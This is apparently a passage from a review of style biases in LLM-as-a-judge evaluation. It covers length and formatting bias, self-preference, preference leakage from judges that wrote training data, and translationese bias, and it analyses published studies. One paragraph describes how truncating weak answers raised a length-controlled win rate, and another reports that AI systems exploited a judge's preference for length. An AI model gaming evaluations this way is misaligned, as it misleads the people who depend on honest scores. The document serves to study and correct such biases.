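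About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

On tests with fixed answers, however, training on the conversations did not improve the base models and sometimes made them worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

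| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When trained on the most data, they used a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Base LLaMA used one in 13% of those cases, and a second answer from ChatGPT did in 83%. In one example, the imitation model's answer about two reinforcement learning methods has the same layout as ChatGPT's (an overview, a list and a summary), but its content is wrong.

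Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expert knowledge missed such errors because the answers sounded confident. That is probably part of the explanation, but the workers were also rewarding a real change, since the imitation models stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions at all. The experiment shows that models can get high ratings despite a large gap in knowledge, but it can't show how much of the rating came from style.

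It also doesn't show that synthetic answers teach only style. The factual questions in the last row of the table raised accuracy, and later work improved other skills too. For example, WebR's model-written answers improved results on IFEval, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

### Length and formatting

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure. AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one of its own. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same model to answer again, either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Against its standard answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

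To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The predicted probability that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x is:

P(m wins) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. Because tanh levels off, each additional word matters less. The third term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

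The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with Δ set to zero. The calculation below treats all 805 instructions as alike so that we can work out the length term from the published win rates. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the win rate.

| Request to GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | Log-odds | Length term | Log-odds without length | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
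| Be concise | 22.9% | −1.214 | −0.887 | −0.327 | 41.9% |
| No special request | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 0.588 | 0.524 | 0.064 | 51.6% |

The adjustment removes nearly all of the detailed answers' advantage. The concise answers stay 8 points below the standard ones, either because the regression misses part of the length effect or because very short answers leave out something useful.

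After the adjustment, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% on the leaderboard, while an open model whose answers were more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase, which was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.07), suggests that the judge had given length more weight than voters did.

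Developers can still exploit the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the bad results to shortness, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

The same method works for other features, such as lists. In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which adds answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression that ranks the models. Chatbot Arena relies on human votes, so the method can correct for people's taste in formatting as well as judges'.

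Newer judges still favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did.

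In verdicts on overall quality, judges and people favoured longer answers equally when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers also contain different material, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that one of the four judges it analysed, Skywork, had no length bias.

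### Self-preference and familiar text

Judges may also favour answers that resemble their own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight models on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already compared. For pairs that included one of the judge's own answers, they calculated:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

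A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed with them in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other, so it scored 0.520, the highest of the eight. Three weaker models had negative scores, which means they undervalued their own answers.

The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so the 278 votes against it are likely to include many close calls and careless votes. Even an unrelated judge would agree with those votes less often than with the votes for GPT-4. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also notes that differences in answer quality can look like bias in simple comparisons.

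Mikhailov and colleagues used a stricter test that compares a judge's preference for its own model or model family with the preferences of both people and unrelated judges. Nine of the twelve combinations they tested still showed self-preference, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Judges did not always favour their own family, however. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of the same GPT-4 version by 7.0.

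The bias also appears in models whose answers rank poorly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges in a medical evaluation favoured their own model's answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel as a whole ranked last.

The cause matters for assistants trained on synthetic data. Developers can solve the problem by choosing a different judge if the judge favours only text it wrote itself, but if it favours any text it finds predictable, an assistant trained on another model's writing could benefit too.

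Wataoka and colleagues found evidence that judges prefer predictable text. They measured each judge's perplexity on the answers, which is lower when the judge finds the text more predictable. People also tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but four of the six open models tested did so more strongly. Tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, which suggests that predictability mattered more than authorship.

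This evidence is a correlation, and predictable answers may also be clearer or more accurate. Later studies found that perplexity explains only part of the preference. In comparisons of English and Chinese answers, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge also had a preference for English that perplexity could not explain.

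*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges that check answers against a list of requirements. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programming but only 1.03 for health questions. The judges' own answers were rarely in the other three quarters, so the comparison could not cover less predictable text.

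Other causes probably contribute. In the programming test, self-preference was stronger for answers the judge identified as its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of an answer and the data used in the judge's later training influence the bias.

### Judges that supplied the training data

Even if no model judges its own answers, the judge may have written the answers that an assistant learned from. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this raises the assistant's score:

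1. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts.
2. They trained separate copies of a base model on each set of answers. The base models were Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B.
3. They compared the resulting assistants in pairs, with the models that had written the training answers as judges. The test prompts came from AlpacaEval and from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

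The assistants in a pair had the same base model and the same training prompts, so they differed only in who had written their training answers. Let W(i, j) be the win rate of the assistant trained by model i when model j is the judge, and let A be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The excess for model i is:

excess(i) = (W(i, i) − A) / A

The leakage score is the average of the excesses for the two models. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above it, which is an excess of 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student gets 40% from GPT-4o and 60% from Gemini, so its excess is also 20% and the leakage score is 20%.

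| Models that wrote the answers and judged | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the choice of judge can change the result. But the score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, not which of them is biased, and the low scores in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences.

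Li, Sun and colleagues tested Mistral assistants trained on GPT-4o or Gemini answers under different conditions. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were from older generations. When the researchers mixed the synthetic answers with human-written ones, the score rose with the synthetic share, and they found no safe threshold.

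The score also depended on the training method. In one experiment, the assistants learned to write from human answers, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose the better of two answers for further training. The score in this experiment was 5.2%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from imitating a judge's writing, and a smaller part from learning its preferences.

To find out which features the judges responded to, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

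| Features removed | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style, such as tone and rhythm | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style or formatting nearly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, but reduced it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. The remaining score could come from features the rewriting missed, or from content, since a judge may prefer answers that include the points it would have made. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, as expected if the judge's taste is involved.

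The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, although a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. A judge can therefore respond to a familiar style without being able to identify its source.

A smaller check compared GPT-4's choices with human preferences. GPT-4 wrongly favored its own student models, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored other models. This difference is calculated in the same way as Wataoka and colleagues' measure, so it has the same weakness if one group of models usually writes better answers. A prompting method did not reduce the difference, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

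### Machine-translated text

A judge that favours machine-translated text would reward translationese itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, looked for this bias in 30 languages. They chose ten with plenty of data, ten with a moderate amount and ten with little.

For each language they took 200 items from Belebele, the reading comprehension test. They paired each text with a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. The judge compared them in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted:

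bias = items where the machine version won in both orders / items where the same version won in both orders

If a judge gave consistent verdicts on 160 of the 200 items and chose the machine version in 40 of those 160, its bias score would be 0.25. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference, so this judge would favor the human version, choosing it in three quarters of its consistent verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score rose as language resources became scarcer, which they describe as a systematic preference for machine-translated text. Their detailed results for an open judge without special training support a weaker claim. In these tests, they also added a factual or logical error to the machine version, so a perfect judge would score 0. The table includes results for Aya's volunteer-written questions and answers.

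| Source of the texts | High-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |

The judge preferred the human version in most consistent verdicts in every language, even in Yoruba, where the score was highest at 0.472. A judge that couldn't read the language and guessed would score about 0.5. The higher scores in low-resource languages could therefore come from poorer understanding as well as from a preference for machine translation, and a test with an added error can't distinguish the two.

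The human texts may also contain translationese. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions and answers in English and had people translate them into every other language. The passages are human translations from English too. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that requiring translators to keep each question consistent with its translated passage could increase translationese.

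Outside English, the Belebele experiment compares a human translation with a machine's reworking of it. It can show whether judges prefer one kind of translation to another, but not whether they prefer translated text to natural text. If judges like translationese in general, the human version benefits too, and the experiment would understate the preference. The Aya texts are a better test because people wrote many of them in their own languages. The increase in low-resource languages is larger with the Aya texts, but the tasks also differ.

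Zhang and colleagues connect the bias to predictability. They calculated the probability a judge assigned to each version, given its English translation. The judge tended to choose the machine version when it was much more predictable than the human one. This resembles the link between self-preference and perplexity, and both are correlations.

They then trained a judge to separate such cues from the information it needs to reach a verdict. Its score for low-resource languages in Aya was 0.164. On a test of judges in 23 languages, the 8-billion-parameter version chose the right answer 91.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% for a judge trained on the same data in the ordinary way. Reducing the bias did not make the judge less accurate, so at least some of the preference for machine text was a mistake.

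### When a preference for style is reasonable

Style is part of what makes an answer useful. A list can be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a longer explanation may answer the reader's next question. In the PRIMEAPE data, people chose the longer answer 10.2 percentage points more often than an even split, and judges 14.9 points more often. About two thirds of the judges' preference for length therefore matched people's preference.

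Imitation can also pass on useful habits. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT answers, because the models had learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does. Similarly, the main benefit of back-translation on natural text was better fluency, which people valued but BLEU did not capture.

A length-controlled score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. But some models are better partly because they explain more, so this score is not necessarily a more accurate measure of quality. Adjusting for lists or headings has the same limitation.

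Still, judges and people who agree on ordinary answers can disagree once developers train for a high score. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because, in the data its creators analysed, people also tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues report that AI systems later exploited the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

Human preference is also an imperfect standard. The crowd workers who liked the imitation models had missed factual errors, so better style can make a wrong answer more convincing. Better style is more clearly a real improvement when the content is equally accurate, or when people still prefer the answer after checking the facts. PRIMEAPE's annotators checked facts where necessary and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair.

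Those annotators often disagreed with the judges. Kappa agreement among the five best judges was 0.46, but their agreement with the annotators was only 0.28. For how natural an answer sounded, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. A majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the judges made many of the same errors. Only one person labelled each pair before a second reviewed it, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.

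### Evidence from self-aligned assistants

The most direct evidence on self-alignment is the rewriting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Training on rewritten answers improved results when GPT-4 was the judge, but not when GPT-4 Turbo was. It also slightly lowered the MMLU score. The gain with GPT-4 could reflect a preference for style, but rewriting also removed irrelevant material.

The imitation and leakage experiments give only indirect evidence about self-alignment, because their assistants learned from separate, usually stronger models. One condition in *Preference Leakage* comes closer. Li, Sun and colleagues first trained Mistral on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, then had it write answers for training a new copy of Mistral. The leakage score was still 19.3% when the second round reused the same prompts and 22.3% when it used new ones. A judge's style can therefore persist when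 a model trains on its own family's writing, but in this experiment the style first came from the judge. A model that starts from its own writing may not have a style that the judge likes.

Training on synthetic data doesn't always produce the style a judge prefers. Alpaca, which was trained on text-davinci-003 outputs, gave short answers. Controlling for length raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 2.6% to 5.9%, so the judge's preference for longer answers had lowered its score.
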